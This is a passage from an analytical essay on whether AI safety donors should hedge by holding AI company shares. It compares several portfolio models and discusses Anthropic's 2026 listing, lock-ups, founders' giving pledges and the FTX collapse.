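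Yields could also fall for reasons compatible with faster growth. In Maresca's model, AI makes shareholders richer, while bond buyers expect to lose income and so save more. Alternatively, most of the gains might go to wealthy households, which save a large part of them. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which counts somewhat against that last explanation. When Björkegren combined open and closed model releases, the overall effect on yields was close to zero.

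Economists haven't settled whether, in theory, expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents another model, in which people race to build up wealth before AI arrives, pushing interest rates up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers are debating the question too. For the donor, low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that AI will arrive late. The bond data show that rising interest rates were not holding AI shares back around past releases, but a sudden move towards 30% growth could be quite different.

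### When AI arrives early and the shares don't pay

The example so far assumes that AI shares always do well in the early-AI world, but they could pay little in some versions of it. Suppose the shares become worthless in a quarter of early-AI cases, while the fund pays as usual, and investors know this. To keep an average multiple of 1.5, the shares must multiply the donor's money by 3.2 in the other early cases. If each dollar donated does 2 units of good in every early case, a dollar invested in the shares still does 2.7 units on average, so the hedge is as good as before. If investors have overlooked the risk, the shares multiply money by only 2.4 when they succeed, and a dollar invested in them does 2.1 units of good on average, less than the fund's 2.25.

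Even at a fair price, the hedge can fail if a dollar does the most good in the cases where the shares are worthless. Suppose a dollar does 4 units of good in those cases and 1⅓ units in the other early cases, which still averages 2. The shares then do only 1.9 units of good. The donor therefore needs to consider how useful money would be in each case where the shares could fail.

In an outright catastrophe, AI shares become worthless, but so does everything else the donor could have owned. The hedge's value therefore depends on the share price beforehand, and it suits a donor who expects to be more alarmed than the market. If investors overlook the danger, the shares may stay expensive until late, and the donor can sell them to fund safety work. If investors see the danger coming, they will sell too, and the donor will have less money when the problem is widely seen as urgent.

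Governments might also take over a company that developed transformative AI, as Chow and colleagues point out, and shareholders could receive much less than the company was worth. Companies could limit their own profits too. OpenAI had a capped-profit structure when the paper came out, and some researchers had proposed a "Windfall Clause", a promise to give away profits above some very high level. State control might make private safety funding less useful, if the government paid for the work itself or shut outsiders out. The shares would then lose value when the donor had less use for the money, so the loss would matter much less.

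Taxes could cancel the hedge without destroying the companies. In the favourable example, the shares gain $1.40 per dollar in the early world. An unforeseen tax that took a third of this gain would leave the shares slightly worse than the fund. In Chen's model, redistribution can also lower the price of AI shares without touching their dividends. Suppose the government takes 30% of what AI owners consume after a singularity, wastes 15% of the proceeds and gives the rest to the household. A household that had 70% of all consumption beforehand then ends up about 10% richer instead of 25% poorer, so it has no reason to pay extra for AI shares as insurance. Investors who expected such a policy would pay less from the start, which would make the hedge cheaper for new buyers but impose a loss on existing owners.

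Legal liability could damage the hedge more. Even without it, a serious accident could lower AI share prices just as policy work became more valuable. The company responsible might also owe enormous damages. Owning shares in several companies helps if only one of them has to pay, but not if courts or legislators make all of them liable for the same kind of harm.

A slowdown is harder to classify. A court or government could order labs to stop developing more advanced models, or the labs could agree to limit their models' capabilities until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

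If a halt were imposed on AI development, AI shares would probably fall, because investors would expect the most profitable systems later or not at all. A donor who thinks money matters most when AI comes early could accept that loss if the halt lasted, since AI would then come late and a hedge is supposed to lose money when the danger recedes. A short halt could be worse. Researchers might have one or two years before development resumed, so safety money could do more good than at any other time, while the donor's shares were at their lowest.

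An agreement among the labs might not hurt the shares. Labs that stop racing could spend less on training, and safeguards that are expensive to demonstrate could keep out new competitors. The existing labs might then make more profit from slightly weaker AI. But the agreed limits could also delay new products by years, leaving the labs with less to sell. The net effect would depend on where the limits were set and who enforced them.

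AI shares could also crash without any change in the technology or the law. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which temporary optimism leads investors to fund a large amount of new capital. If the optimism ends late enough, the value of the companies falls but the capital remains. In the case of AI, investors could lose a great deal of money while the data centres they paid for kept running and AI kept advancing. Safety work might be as urgent as before, but the donor would have less to spend on it.

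Finally, the shares could pay in full but too late. It takes time to sell them, move the money and find people to fund, and an employee in a lock-up can't start by selling. But the donor can sell before transformative AI arrives, because prices should rise as investors become surer that it is coming. In the two-world example, suppose that new evidence raises the odds of the early world from 50% to 80%. Ignoring interest over the time that remains, each dollar the donor invested is now worth 0.8 × $2.40 + 0.2 × $0.60, or $2.04. Waiting until the early world is certain would bring in another 18%. That gain is too small to justify the delay if it uses up the last year in which a new research team could finish anything, so the donor should decide in advance what evidence would make them sell. This plan fails if AI goes from looking distant to being out of control before the market reacts.

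## Portfolio models of how much to hold

Three models of the hedge seem to give conflicting results. In Jonas Vollmer's spreadsheet, the hedge is worth an extra 2% return a year. In Dickens's 2022 model, the next dollar is usually better put elsewhere. The Total Portfolio Project thinks an AI safety donor could plausibly hold a fifth of their money in AI shares. All three results depend on assumed inputs, so they can't establish that AI shares will pay off when safety money does the most good. But they show which assumptions matter, and much of the conflict comes from what each model compares the shares with.

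### A spreadsheet with two worlds

Vollmer adapted an existing spreadsheet and posted his model in the comments on Hillebrandt's post. Over the ten years it covers, AI shares return 20% a year in the early-AI world and a little less than the global market in the late-AI world. Money is ten times as useful in the early world. Vollmer kept the average return on AI shares at or below the market's, because otherwise the model would mostly measure a bet on AI companies. He set the donor's risk aversion to 1.

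The figures in the discussion fit together if the early world has a probability of about 2%. Suppose the market grows at 5% a year in both worlds. AI shares then have the same average growth rate if they grow at 4.7% in the late world. Since money is ten times as useful in the early world, that world gets a weight of 0.02 × 10, or 0.2, against 0.98 for the late world. This is 17% of the total. In continuously compounded terms, AI shares beat the market by 13.4 points a year in the early world and trail it by 0.3 in the late one, so

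value of the hedge = 17% × 13.4 − 83% × 0.3 = about 2% a year

The result depends heavily on money being ten times as useful. If it is only twice as useful, as in the favourable two-world example, the hedge is worth about 0.2% a year. The chance of the early world also matters. If it is 20%, and money is ten times as useful, the shares must lose about half their value over ten years in the late world to have the same expected payout as the market. The hedge is still worth about 6% a year in that case.

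One reader thought that AI shares might do far better than 20% a year, perhaps growing a hundredfold. A 2% chance of turning $1 into $100 in ten years is worth $2 on average, compared with $1.63 from putting $1 in the market. Shares with those odds would be a bargain whether or not the buyer cared about AI safety.

Another commenter objected that AI shares are more volatile than the market, which slows compound growth. A portfolio that gains 15% one year and loses 15% the next ends about 2% down. With swings of 30%, it ends 9% down. The usual approximation is

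compound growth = average yearly return − volatility² / 2

If the market grows at 5% a year with a volatility of 15%, its average yearly return is 6.1%. AI shares with the same average return but a volatility of 30% grow at only about 1.6% a year. When the commenter put these figures into Vollmer's spreadsheet, the 2% gain became a loss of 1.1% a year.

This objection matters less to a donor for whom each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Such a donor cares about the average amount of money, which volatility doesn't lower, even though it lowers the typical outcome. The objection holds at the risk aversion of 1 that Vollmer assumed, because compound growth is then the right measure.

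Vollmer replied that the donor could offset the extra risk by owning fewer shares overall. He also expected the best holding to be above zero even if the commenter was right. The 2% gain and the 1.1% loss both come from comparing a portfolio of only AI shares with one that follows the market, but the first few dollars moved into AI shares add little risk. The commenter later wrote a version that searches for the best mix. It put 8.2% in AI shares and the rest in the global market, using inputs he called fairly arbitrary.

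The same commenter calculated that if money were 100 times as useful in the early world, the hedge would be worth 24% a year despite the slower growth. That figure is too high, because if the market grows at 5% in both worlds, AI shares beat it by only 15 percentage points even in the early world, and no weighting of the two worlds can exceed 15. The weighted sum above gives about 8%.

### Where the next dollar should go

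Dickens expected the effective altruism community to take at least ten years to reach its ideal portfolio, so he instead asked which change would help most in the meantime. In his model, donors sell a little of something they already own and put the money into one of two alternatives.

The existing holding represents the shares that large donors own for historical reasons, often in a company they founded. One alternative is the best ordinary portfolio, the one an investor would choose for return and risk alone. Dickens used two versions. The global market portfolio holds shares and bonds from around the world. The factor portfolio, which resembles his own investments, favours cheap shares and shares that have been rising, and adds a fund that follows market trends. The other alternative is the hedge asset, such as a basket of AI companies.

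| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Expected return at 30% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holding | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | 8% |

Dickens assumed that donors had half their money in the existing holding, half in the ordinary portfolio and none in AI shares. Dickens also assumed that they could borrow at 2% a year and would accept 30% volatility, about twice that of the world's stock markets.

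The last column shows why the ordinary portfolio usually won. Without borrowing, AI shares earn five points a year more than the cost of borrowing, while the global market portfolio earns three. But AI shares have a volatility of 25%, compared with 9% for the global market portfolio. At 30% volatility, a donor can hold 3.3 times as much of the global market portfolio as they could without borrowing, and earn ten points more than the cost of borrowing. They can hold only 1.2 times as much in AI shares, and earn six points more. At equal risk, the hedge therefore starts four points a year behind the global market portfolio and about eleven behind the factor portfolio.

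A reader asked why Dickens borrowed to hold the ordinary portfolio but not the AI shares. Dickens replied that he had scaled both to the same volatility.

### How strong the link must be

The hedge can make up the four points in two ways. It earns a mission-correlated return, and it diversifies what donors already own. In Dickens's inputs, the global market portfolio has an average correlation of 0.8 with the donors' current investments, because it already makes up half of them. AI shares have an average correlation of 0.65. At 30% volatility, this difference is worth about 1.35 points a year for each unit of risk aversion. The hedge therefore breaks even when

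correlation needed = (4% − 1.35% × risk aversion) / (30% × volatility of AI progress)

This calculation can resolve a discrepancy in Dickens's essay, which lists risk aversion as 1.5 in the main text but argues for 2 in an appendix. The table compares the correlations he reported with those the formula gives at each value.

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, as Dickens reported | Formula, risk aversion 2 | Formula, risk aversion 1.5 |
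|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

The reported results assume a risk aversion of 2, which Dickens said he chose to be generous to mission hedging. At 1.5, AI shares would need a considerably stronger correlation with AI progress to be worth buying. Dickens estimated a correlation of around 0.2 or 0.3 for a simple hedge, such as a semiconductor index. When AI progress has a volatility of 15% or 20%, a hedge with a correlation of 0.3 is worth buying at a risk aversion of 2 but not at 1.5. If the volatility is below 10%, Dickens found that no plausible correlation was enough.

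One result in the essay doesn't fit this pattern. In another appendix, Dickens reported that at a volatility of 51%, the hedge needed a correlation of at least 0.4 to beat the global market portfolio. He had found that 0.25 was enough at a volatility of 20%, and higher volatility makes any given correlation more valuable, so the required correlation should have been lower at 51%. The formula puts it below 0.1. The appendix may have used different settings, and I would not read its figure as evidence that a very uncertain future weakens the hedge.

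The hedge did worse than the factor portfolio even with optimistic figures for volatility and correlation. A donor's view of the hedge may therefore depend on whether they believe a carefully chosen ordinary portfolio can earn 9% a year with 13% volatility. Dickens believed it could, but included the global market portfolio for readers who didn't.

### If AI shares beat the market

All of these results assume that AI shares earn the same return as the stock market. Dickens found that with a correlation of 0.2 and 10% volatility in AI progress, both unfavourable to the hedge, AI shares would have to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to be better than the global market portfolio. They would have to beat the market by ten points a year to be better than the factor portfolio with those inputs, or three with favourable ones.

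The formula above gives similar answers to the full model in two of these cases, but about six points instead of ten in the other, so it is only a rough guide.

One point a year is smaller than the error in any forecast of the return on AI shares, and the asset-pricing models disagree about whether investors should expect these shares to earn more or less than others. A donor with even a mild belief that the market underrates AI could reasonably buy the shares, though not as a hedge.

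Dickens put a 70% probability on AI safety donors being right not to add a hedge to their current investments, and 60% on their being right not to own extra AI shares for any reason. He saw a 20% chance that he had missed a critical consideration, which he thought was equally likely to help or hurt the case for hedging. He also thought there was a 90% chance that his secondary inputs, taken together, made the hedge look better than it is, which is one reason he still leaned against it.

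### Donors who cannot borrow

Dickens thought donors who can't borrow should probably put their next dollar into the hedge. Without leverage, the global market portfolio earns 5% a year and AI shares earn 7%, about the same as a fund that owns only shares. These donors give up no return by hedging, but they take more risk.

An earlier essay by Dickens reached the opposite conclusion, recommending no hedge for most investors who couldn't borrow. In that essay, the donor hedges by buying the companies linked to the problem and betting against the whole market. This combined position had an expected return of zero, so each dollar assigned to it stopped earning the market's return. A donor who sells part of an index fund to buy AI shares still earns a return on every dollar, so the later essay describes that donor's choice better.

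Dickens didn't treat borrowing as a serious obstacle, because wealthy investors can get cheap loans against their portfolios and others can buy funds that borrow on their behalf. But he expected that the effective altruism community would never use as much leverage as was optimal in his model. The leveraged portfolio is irrelevant to donors who would never borrow.

Donors have sound reasons to be reluctant to use leverage. In Dickens's historical data, American shares leveraged to a volatility of 30% lost 96% of their value between 1929 and 1932. He estimated that a well-diversified portfolio at the same volatility would have lost about 85% in the Great Depression and 70% around 2008. Lenders can also force an investor to sell during a crash. An AI safety donor who lost most of their money a year before AI arrived would have been much better off with almost any unleveraged portfolio.

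Dickens also calculated the ideal portfolio for a community that could rearrange all its investments at once and borrow for free. The community would put 5% to 24% of its wealth in the hedge and 296% to 538% in the ordinary portfolio. He warned against taking these figures as realistic limits. With total investment capped at twice the donors' wealth, the ideal portfolio contained no hedge.

### A fifth of the portfolio

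The Total Portfolio Project's estimate in *When to diversify?* grew out of the work of its founder, Harris. *A Framework for Investing with Altruism* (Harris, 2021) proposed judging an investment by its "total portfolio return", which is its financial return plus its effects on the investor's mission. One of those effects is the mission-correlated return.

For a donor focused on AI risk, the project used a correlation of 0.3 and a fairly low volatility for the good that a dollar does. These assumptions give AI shares a mission-correlated return of about 1% a year (range 0.4% to 3%). The project considered it plausible that a donor with reasonable but low risk aversion would hold 20% of their portfolio in AI shares.

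The Total Portfolio Project took its AI inputs from Dickens's research, so its model isn't independent support for the correlation of 0.3. The main difference between the two models is that Dickens required AI shares to beat a leveraged portfolio, while the project estimated what they would add to a portfolio.

A formula from Dickens's earlier essay shows how an extra 1% a year can justify a holding of that size:

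best holding = (correlation × volatility of the value of money) / (risk aversion × volatility of the hedge)

The hedge in this formula is a swap of index-fund shares for AI shares, so its volatility is the volatility of the difference between their returns. Dickens put this at about 20% for a typical industry. With a correlation of 0.3 and a volatility of 15% for the value of money, the best holding is 22.5% at a risk aversion of 1 and 11% at a risk aversion of 2. This holding is in addition to any AI shares already in the index fund. Harris derived the same formula from his own framework.

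A funder needs less of a more volatile hedge because each dollar of it provides more protection. A funder who considered only the mission-correlated return would instead hold more of it.

The project warned readers not to take its numbers literally, and its other examples show how much they depend on the inputs. For a donor who funds space governance and could invest in SpaceX, it assumed a stronger correlation and a more volatile value of money. This raised the mission-correlated return to 8% a year and made it plausible to hold more than half the portfolio in SpaceX. The largest effect it found was minus 10% a year, for buying more of the risky company that effective altruists already owned heavily.

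Small donors' gifts are too small to exhaust the good opportunities, which might justify going much further than 20%. The project acknowledged an argument that their risk aversion should therefore be lower by orders of magnitude, but it recommended a smaller reduction because the model could be wrong and because many small donors following the same advice would add up to a large donor.

### Why the estimates vary so much

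Two sets of inputs, both of which someone could defend, give mission-correlated returns that differ by a factor of more than ten.

| | Cautious inputs | Bold inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Volatility of the value of safety money | 15% | 60% |
| Volatility of AI shares | 25% | 40% |
| Mission-correlated return | 1.1% a year | 12% a year |
| Gain in expected good over ten years | about 12% | about 210% |

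The cautious inputs come close to Dickens's break-even case, in which AI shares and the leveraged global market portfolio are about equally good. With the bold inputs, AI shares easily beat the global market portfolio. Scaled down to a volatility of 30%, the shares have a mission-correlated return of 9% a year, more than double the four-point gap.

Most of the difference comes from how volatile the value of safety money is. Raising that volatility from 15% to 60% quadruples the mission-correlated return, while the higher correlation and the more volatile shares each increase it by about two thirds. However, the value of safety money is also the input with the least data. We have share prices for AI companies and test scores for AI models, but no record of how much good an extra dollar of safety funding did each year.

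Over a decade, a yearly volatility of 15% means a factor of about 2.6 between worlds one standard deviation above and below the middle, as it did for AI progress. At 60%, a dollar does about 44 times as much good in the higher world as in the lower one. Vollmer's factor of ten would correspond to a yearly volatility of about 36%. With that figure and the other cautious inputs, AI shares have a mission-correlated return of 2.7% a year.

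A ratio of 44 is hard to reconcile with most accounts of what safety money can buy. The arrival date changed the value of a dollar by a factor of about three at most in the examples where research ideas run out or new teams need time to start. The pass-mark account produced a factor of seven, but it could go in either direction. To accept the bold inputs, a donor would therefore have to believe that money is nearly useless in some worlds and very valuable in others, and know which are which. I find the cautious figure, or even two or three times that figure, easier to defend.

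### Inputs that have aged

Several of Dickens's inputs look doubtful after four years of rapid change in AI. The table shows the correlation needed to match the global market portfolio when one input changes at a time. Every row uses the break-even formula with a risk aversion of 2, and all but one keep the volatility of AI progress at 20%.

| Change to the inputs | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
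| None | 0.22 |
| Donors' existing holding is already AI shares | 0.67 |
| AI shares have a volatility of 40% instead of 25% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary portfolio has a correlation of 0.2 with AI progress | 0.42 |
| AI progress has a volatility of 40% | 0.11 |
| Borrowing costs 3% instead of 2% | none |

Dickens assumed that AI safety donors owned no AI shares as a hedge, and admitted that this favoured hedging because some already owned extra AI shares for other reasons. The assumption is now much harder to accept. Carol N points out that many donors have committed to give away shares they can't yet sell in companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. She also doubts that many people who expect a singularity in 2029 are keeping all their money in cash. If the existing holding in Dickens's model is AI shares, buying more no longer diversifies it. The correlation needed to justify buying more then triples,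 to well above the 0.5 that he took as a realistic upper limit.

He also assumed that the global market portfolio had no correlation with AI progress. That was a rounded estimate from data for 2008 to 2021, and he called it unstable because other date ranges gave quite different results. AI companies now make up much more of the market, so an index fund already provides some of the hedge. *Will You Be Forced to Own SpaceX and Other AI Stocks?* (Stein, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI are all going public, so index fund owners could soon own parts of them too.

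Other changes help the hedge. Dickens's lowest estimate of the volatility of AI progress, 4.3%, came from movements in a Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive. He converted the forecast into a rate of progress by dividing one by the years remaining. In April 2022, the typical forecast was 22 years, which gives a rate of 4.5% a year. A forecast of six years would give 16.7%, nearly three of his standard deviations higher. Anyone whose forecast has shortened that much since 2022 has reason to doubt that AI progress is as steady as his estimate implies.

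The cost of borrowing has an even larger effect. When Dickens wrote, a large American broker charged less than 2% on big loans, and interest rates rose sharply soon afterwards. If borrowing costs 3% and expected returns stay the same, the leveraged portfolio's advantage shrinks to less than two points. Diversification alone then makes AI shares the better choice, even if their returns have no link to AI progress. But expected returns on shares and bonds may rise with interest rates, and if they rise as much as the cost of borrowing, the advantage goes back to the original four points.

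These changes can also offset one another. Suppose AI progress has a volatility of 40%, the existing holding is AI shares, and the ordinary portfolio has a correlation of 0.2 with AI progress. If borrowing still costs 2%, the next dollar of AI shares needs a correlation of 0.53 with AI progress to match the leveraged global market portfolio. That is slightly more than Dickens thought a realistic hedge could achieve.

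## What AI safety donors already own

In Dickens's model, the correlation needed to justify buying more AI shares triples if donors already own some. Several of the largest AI safety donors now do, mainly through stakes in Anthropic. Their stakes are a large part of the community portfolio, which is all the assets that AI safety donors own and intend to give.

### The largest holdings

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn, one of the main funders of AI safety, describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. This is mission hedging, since he can give more when he is richer, and he thinks his giving is more needed if AI progresses faster. He also argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found other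 investors.

Stakes in startups are hard to sell, which Tallinn calls a big constraint on his giving, and he accepts that the policy doesn't work well if AI arrives very soon. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his money, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. When a reader asked why the grants weren't larger, given his wealth, he cited the difficulty of selling his assets and the price of cryptocurrency, and said that about half of his giving doesn't appear in those totals.

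Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund AI safety through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to AI safety and other causes, including global health and animal welfare, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit they haven't named, to avoid profiting from it personally. As long as the nonprofit keeps the shares, the money available for giving still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price.

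Anthropic's seven founders and its 5,300 employees have much larger stakes. The founders' equity was worth about $140 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing in November 2026, and they say they will give away 80% of it, or $112 billion.

The staff may own even more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes rules under which current and former staff, consultants, and non-founder officers and directors could together sell up to 316 million shares at first, capped at 10% of their locked holdings. If 316 million is the full 10%, the group has about 3.2 billion shares and rights to shares. At the listing price, those were worth about $260 billion, before subtracting what some holders must pay to exercise their options.

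### The listing and the price since

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. News reports put the company's value at a record $1.5 trillion, which fits the day's first trade, at $111.50. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counted 13.4 billion shares, which were worth about $1.1 trillion at the $83 offer price.

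The price then swung widely. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. They fell as low as $73.85 the following week and recovered to $106.45 by 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). They reached a record $124.17 on 4 December, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

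| | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $150 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| Low point, the following week | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| Morning of 4 December | $114.44 | $154 billion |

The pledge's value rose by about $55 billion in less than two weeks. Expectations about when transformative AI will arrive probably didn't change that much in that time. AiSeek links the rebound to debate about Anthropic's growth and spending and about proposals to slow some AI development. Technology shares in general had also been falling before the rebound. A donor with most of their wealth in this one share therefore has a very noisy hedge.

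### Charity in general and AI safety in particular

The $112 billion is a pledge to charity, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. In its share filing, Anthropic calls the pledge voluntary and revocable (Sataua, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, 2026). The founders haven't said when they will give the money or to whom (Focal News, *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity*, 2026).

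There is reason to expect AI safety to receive some of this money. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours both AI safety and global health, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). But charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive it, and at least one founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, an American savings programme for children.

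Larger totals in the news are even less specific to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. If that means 5% of the shares outstanding, the fund's stake was worth about $56 billion at the offer price. Adding these figures together and counting the total as AI safety money would be a serious mistake.

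But even a small fraction of the founders' pledge would change the field. AI safety advocates estimated in 2025 that the field spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year, including about $100 million on technical research. If the founders gave 1% of their pledge to AI safety over ten years, that would be $112 million a year at the offer price, enough to double spending on technical research. If they gave 10%, it would be $1.1 billion a year, more than the whole field was spending.

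Past fortunes give some reason to doubt how much these donors will give and how soon. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", although he expects the sense of peril around AI to make these donors act more urgently. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, expects them to give sooner than earlier generations did, but he has a commercial interest in that outcome because Daffy manages charitable accounts and works with Anthropic.

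Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity with Class N shares, which have no voting rights but generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the match covers gifts of shares but not gifts of cash from selling them, employees have a reason other than hedging to hold Anthropic stock. The match also makes the community's portfolio more concentrated, because the company contributes the same stock.

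### Rich on paper until spring

Most of this wealth is still locked up. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After the first release to staff, about 303 million more shares unlock on each of 15 December and 5 January, followed by 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. These later releases may include other investors' shares. By early February, about 1.6 billion shares will have unlocked, roughly a tenth of the 15.5 billion covered by lock-up agreements. Another 1.7 billion unlock shortly after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, and the rest unlock in stages over the following year.

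A donor with locked shares bears the price risk but can't sell them to raise money. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a recent case in which shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, and employees who kept theirs lost money. Michael Kramer, a fund manager writing in MarketWatch, expects the steady release of Anthropic shares to push the price down. But the release dates are public, so buyers may already have allowed for them, and holders who can sell may choose not to.

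For a hedge, when donors can sell their shares matters more than the average price they get. Suppose that in January 2027 the evidence that advanced AI would arrive early became overwhelming, and AI shares soared. An Anthropic employee might hold millions of dollars in stock but be able to sell only a small part of it, while a research group needed the money that month. The group could start hiring before the rest could be sold if it had a firm promise from the employee, but not if the employee had only made a revocable pledge with no named recipient.

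The same restrictions could briefly make other donors' money more valuable. If AI arrived while most Anthropic shares were still locked, a donor with ordinary listed AI shares could sell them and pay for work that richer donors couldn't yet fund. This advantage would disappear as the lock-ups ended.

### When every donor is rich at once

Suppose every AI safety donor holds only the AI shares from the two-world example, so that each dollar becomes $2.40 in the early-AI world and 60 cents in the late one. The donors are then four times as rich in the early world. In general, an extra dollar does more good in the early world only if

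need in the early world ÷ need in the late world > (wealth in the early world ÷ wealth in the late world)^risk aversion

Here "need" means the good a dollar would do if donors were equally rich in both worlds, and risk aversion applies to all donors' combined giving. The need must be more than four times as great in the early world if risk aversion is 1, and more than eight times as great if it is 1.5, because 4^1.5 is 8.

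The threshold is lower if donors hold only part of their money in AI shares and the rest in the fund.

| Share of the community portfolio in AI equity | Wealth in the early world, as a multiple of wealth in the late world | Need ratio required, risk aversion 1 | Need ratio required, risk aversion 1.5 | Need ratio required, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
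| 75% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |

These thresholds are hard to meet. When good research ideas ran out quickly, the need was about three times as great in the early world. That ratio would justify buying more AI shares if donors held half their wealth in them, except at a risk aversion of 2, but not if they held all of it. For the new research team that took two years to get started, the ratio was 1.3, which is below even the thresholds in the first row. The pass-mark account could produce a ratio of seven, but only if safety turned out to be fairly easy.

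In the favourable version of the two-world example, a dollar did twice as much good in the early world as in the late one. If all donors are four times as rich in that early world and their risk aversion is 1, an extra dollar does only half as much good there as in the late world. That is the same ratio as in the unfavourable version, where the shares did a fifth less good than the fund. The assumptions about AI are the same as in the favourable version, so the hedge fails here because too many donors own the shares.

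The calculation treats donors' wealth as the field's spending, but the two can differ. If governments or donors without AI shares pay for half of all safety work, and give the same amount in both worlds, total spending behaves as it does in the 50% row. If the danger became obvious, founders who had planned to give to global health might also switch to AI safety, which would make the early world more crowded. If founders broke their pledges, it would be less crowded than you would expect from their wealth.

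Lock-ups can temporarily reverse this result. If donors could sell only a tenth of their shares in the early world, they would have 24 cents to spend per dollar invested, compared with 60 cents in a late world where they could sell every share. At a risk aversion of 1, an extra dollar would do two and a half times as much good in the early world, even if the need were the same in both. For an outsider, listed AI shares could therefore be a better hedge against AI arriving in the next few months than against AI arriving in 2029, if anyone can use the money that quickly.

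### FTX and the risk of a crash

The effective altruism movement has already lost a fortune it was counting on. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, funded many of the movement's causes, including AI safety. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its best-known founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The funding stopped when the company failed, but the charities needed it as much as before.

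*When to diversify?*, an essay by the Total Portfolio Project, had warned about this kind of concentration in theory. The project drafted the essay earlier in 2022 and published it after the collapse, citing the collapse as circumstantial support for the argument. The essay concluded that most donors in the movement should make their investments as unrelated as they reasonably can to what other donors own. In practice, that might mean owning less cryptocurrency and fewer shares in certain technology companies than an ordinary investor.

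Nobody had reason to expect crypto profits to arrive when safety money was most needed, so FTX doesn't show that AI shares are a bad hedge. But it does show that donors can lose money through a failure specific to one company. If Anthropic lost a lawsuit or its customers to a rival lab, the community's largest fortune would shrink, and AI could still arrive early. A basket of AI companies would protect donors against that, but Anthropic's founders and staff mostly don't own one.

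FTX also owned part of Anthropic, bought for about $500 million. In 2024 the people winding up the exchange sold this stake of roughly 8% for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. At the 2026 offer price, 8% of Anthropic was worth about $89 billion. New share issues would have diluted the stake, but even half of it would have been worth more than $40 billion. Shares work as a hedge only if the owner can keep them until they rise in value, and FTX could not because its exchange had failed and it owed the money to its customers.

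In 2024, Todd raised the same worry about the assets donors already own, warning that AI shares could crash. He used option prices to estimate that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. A reader who used a different measure from the same market got about 5%. Todd expected other speculative investments to fall at the same time as AI shares, so some donors' capital might halve. A crash could also damage the cause politically, since people who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists.

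A crash would probably make AI look further off, as a hedger would hope, but Todd thought a 50% fall would lengthen his forecast by only a couple of years and make little difference to how much he thought the world should spend on AI safety. If he is right and every donor's wealth halves, then with a risk aversion of 1 an extra dollar does about twice as much good as before the crash, just when donors who held AI shares would have the least to give.

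### The case for selling at once

In 2025, several AI safety advocates urged people with shares in frontier labs to sell them and donate most of the proceeds immediately. They accepted that the shares might rise much faster than the market, but argued that the value of a donated dollar would fall faster than the shares could grow. They also admitted that their case was deliberately one-sided.

Their starting premise was that spending on AI safety would jump once Anthropic staff could sell their shares. The AI safety community was probably worth tens of billions of dollars but spent only a few per cent of that a year, largely because so many of its assets were hard to sell. Rich people who had never given to AI safety might also start giving. Meanwhile, good projects were short of funds.

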